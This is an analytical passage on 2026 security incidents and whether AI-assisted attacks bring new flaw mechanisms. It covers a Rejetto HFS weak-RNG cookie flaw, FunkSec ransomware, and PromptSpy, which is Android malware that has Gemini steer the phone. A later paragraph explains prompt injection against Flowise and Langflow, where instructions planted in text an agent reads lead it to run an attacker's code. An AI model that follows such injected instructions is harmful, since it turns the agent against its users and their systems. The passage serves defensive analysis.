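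Rejetto HFS is a program for sharing files over the web. When a user logs in, it gives the browser a signed cookie whose signature is supposed to prove that the server issued it. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-61500* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, explains that HFS derived its signing key from an ordinary random-number generator and revealed other outputs of that generator to anyone who started to log in. An attacker could use those outputs to work out the key and forge an administrator's cookie.

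Researchers at the security company Horizon3 found this flaw with Anthropic's Mythos model. According to a notice of 4 December on Horizon3's *Proactive Security Virtual Summit* page, CISA has added it to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. INCIBE's record of the flaw dates from 13 July, and attackers used it in October 2026, within a day of a detailed write-up. The attack was therefore a quick response to new details about a flaw that had been public for almost three months.

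Predictable values are an old weakness that attackers exploit without any known help from AI. Help Net Security's *CISA to federal agencies* (2026) describes an attack on Ivanti's remote-access appliances that combined three zero-days, one of which involved predictable numbers or identifiers. Programmers can avoid the Rejetto flaw by using a random-number generator designed for cryptography. Like parameterised queries, this defence works against the whole class of flaw, but programmers have to use it everywhere it is needed.

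FunkSec is the clearest case of surface diversity. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) identifies seven variants of this ransomware, all compiled from the same codebase between 1 and 6 January 2025. The variants turned off Windows' built-in antivirus program, deleted backup copies and displayed a ransom note. Palo Alto's software raised an alert for every variant that ran on a protected computer.

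Unit 42 takes the pace, seven versions of one program compiled in six days, as a sign that a language model helped. One may have, but a programmer can easily work that fast without AI. Other researchers examined the code and judged that a model had written part of it, which is better evidence.

### The search for a mechanism new to defenders

FunkSec came from a collection of 405 malware samples with some connection to AI. Only 12 of the samples had appeared on customers' computers, and Unit 42 found that none of the 405 required a new method of detection. The 12 came from five malware families. The published list shows eight of them as FunkSec files, although the text counts seven variants. If each family counts as one kind, the effective number of kinds at order 2, calculated from the list, is about 2.1.

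This is too little evidence to rule out new mechanisms. If the 12 samples were independent, finding none that needed a new defence would still be compatible with a true share of up to about 22%. If they are counted as five independent families instead, the limit rises to about 45%. The computer records also end in June 2025, so they don't cover malware written with the much stronger models of 2026. A company that sells detection software also has a commercial reason to emphasise that its existing products work.

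Google's May 2026 report includes more recent malware. Russian-linked attackers used two programs, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, against Ukrainian organisations. Both contained large amounts of useless AI-written code to hide their purpose. LONGSTREAM, for example, checked the computer's daylight-saving setting 32 times. Such code changes how a program looks without changing what it does.

PromptSpy, a malicious Android program, sends a description of the phone's screen to Google's Gemini model, which returns instructions for where to tap or swipe. This lets it operate apps whose layouts its makers didn't foresee. It also resists removal by covering the uninstall button with an invisible layer that absorbs taps. Using a model to control the phone is new, but PromptSpy still relies on Android's accessibility interface, which lets one app read and operate others. Blocking that access stops the technique,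 however well the model interprets the screen.

Of the mechanisms in these records, prompt injection comes closest to requiring a new defence. An attacker puts instructions in text that a language model will read, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Help Net Security describes such attacks on Flowise and Langflow, tools for connecting AI agents to other software. The injected text can lead the system to run the attacker's code.

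Prompt injection violates the same assumption as SQL injection, that data will not be treated as instructions. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by keeping the two separate, but a language model receives both as one stream of text, and developers have no reliable equivalent. They can still limit the damage by restricting what the agent may run. Prompt injection is a new mechanism that AI products created, but people discovered it before AI systems began finding flaws on a large scale, so an AI attacker did not invent it.

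New AI products can bring back old mechanisms as well as add new ones. VulnCheck counted 28 flaws in AI products that attackers were first known to exploit in the first half of 2026, and Google's examples include an ordinary command injection in the model gateway LiteLLM.

Attackers using AI also seem to favour known flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group observed the North Korean group APT45 sending thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse published vulnerabilities and test exploits for them. Other attackers experimented with an add-on that gives a model information from more than 85,000 vulnerability reports, all from 2010 to 2016. These examples may help a model recognise old types of mistake in new programs, but they give it little help in finding new types.

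### Hidden attacks, uncertain credit and old headings

As with Google's reviews of zero-days, the most original attacks may be missing from these records. In the Ivanti case, the attackers evaded the tool customers use to check whether their appliance has been altered, so a compromised customer could still get a clean result. An attacker with an unknown mechanism also has good reason to use it sparingly, since each use gives defenders a chance to study it.

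Counts of known zero-days don't show how many remain hidden. In ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026), Steve Povolny of the security firm Exabeam gives two possible reasons for the small rise in zero-day attacks. Models may not yet be good enough to find important zero-days, or attackers may be finding many and keeping them secret. Povolny considers secrecy less likely because so many researchers are searching with AI. But PHP2Shell and the HTTP/2 Bomb show that models can find important flaws. Attackers may not need many zero-days while so many systems still contain published flaws.

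Much of the rise may come from August 2026, for which AI Central, citing Google, reports 22 zero-days. An average of 11 a month from January to August implies about 88 in total, so the other seven months averaged about 9.4, not far above the 2025 average of 8. The August surge could be the start of a trend, or it could reflect a single campaign or several vendors announcing flaws at once.

It is also hard to tell which attacks used AI. Google inferred that the criminals in the two-factor case had used it from the style of their script, which contained textbook-like explanations and an invented severity score. Google didn't believe they had used Gemini, so it presumably had no record of their prompts to confirm the inference. An attacker can delete such clues from a script in minutes, so the known cases probably overrepresent careless attackers.

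Credit for discoveries is also uncertain. CVE records have no standard field for AI involvement, and cloud companies often fix flaws in their own services without requesting a record. Where researchers mention AI, its role varies widely. VulnCheck's count includes a flaw in the messaging program ActiveMQ that the researcher Naveen Sunkavally found with Claude's help and that attackers later exploited. Sunkavally always has Claude make a first pass through the source code, which is very different from an agent finding and proving a flaw on its own.

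Vulnerability catalogues can contain duplicate records and inconsistent classifications. Four of the flaws in Anthropic's list of 95 records appear twice under different CVE numbers, so the list covers only 91 separate findings. Sonatype's *The AI Vulnerability Storm* reports that in April 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, narrowed the range of flaws it annotates in its national database. Analysts will therefore rely more on information from software makers and security companies, which may classify the same flaw differently.

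A label such as "other" doesn't show that a flaw is new either. INCIBE gives the type of the Rejetto flaw as unavailable or other, although predictable random numbers are a well-known weakness. Anthropic's list also puts a stack overflow in LibreOffice under "other", and that class is even older. It is harder to notice when a familiar label covers something new. The HTTP/2 Bomb is a form of resource exhaustion, an old category that includes attacks already stopped by the limit on header size. An analyst who counted only categories would find nothing new, even though servers with that limit needed a further limit to stop this attack.
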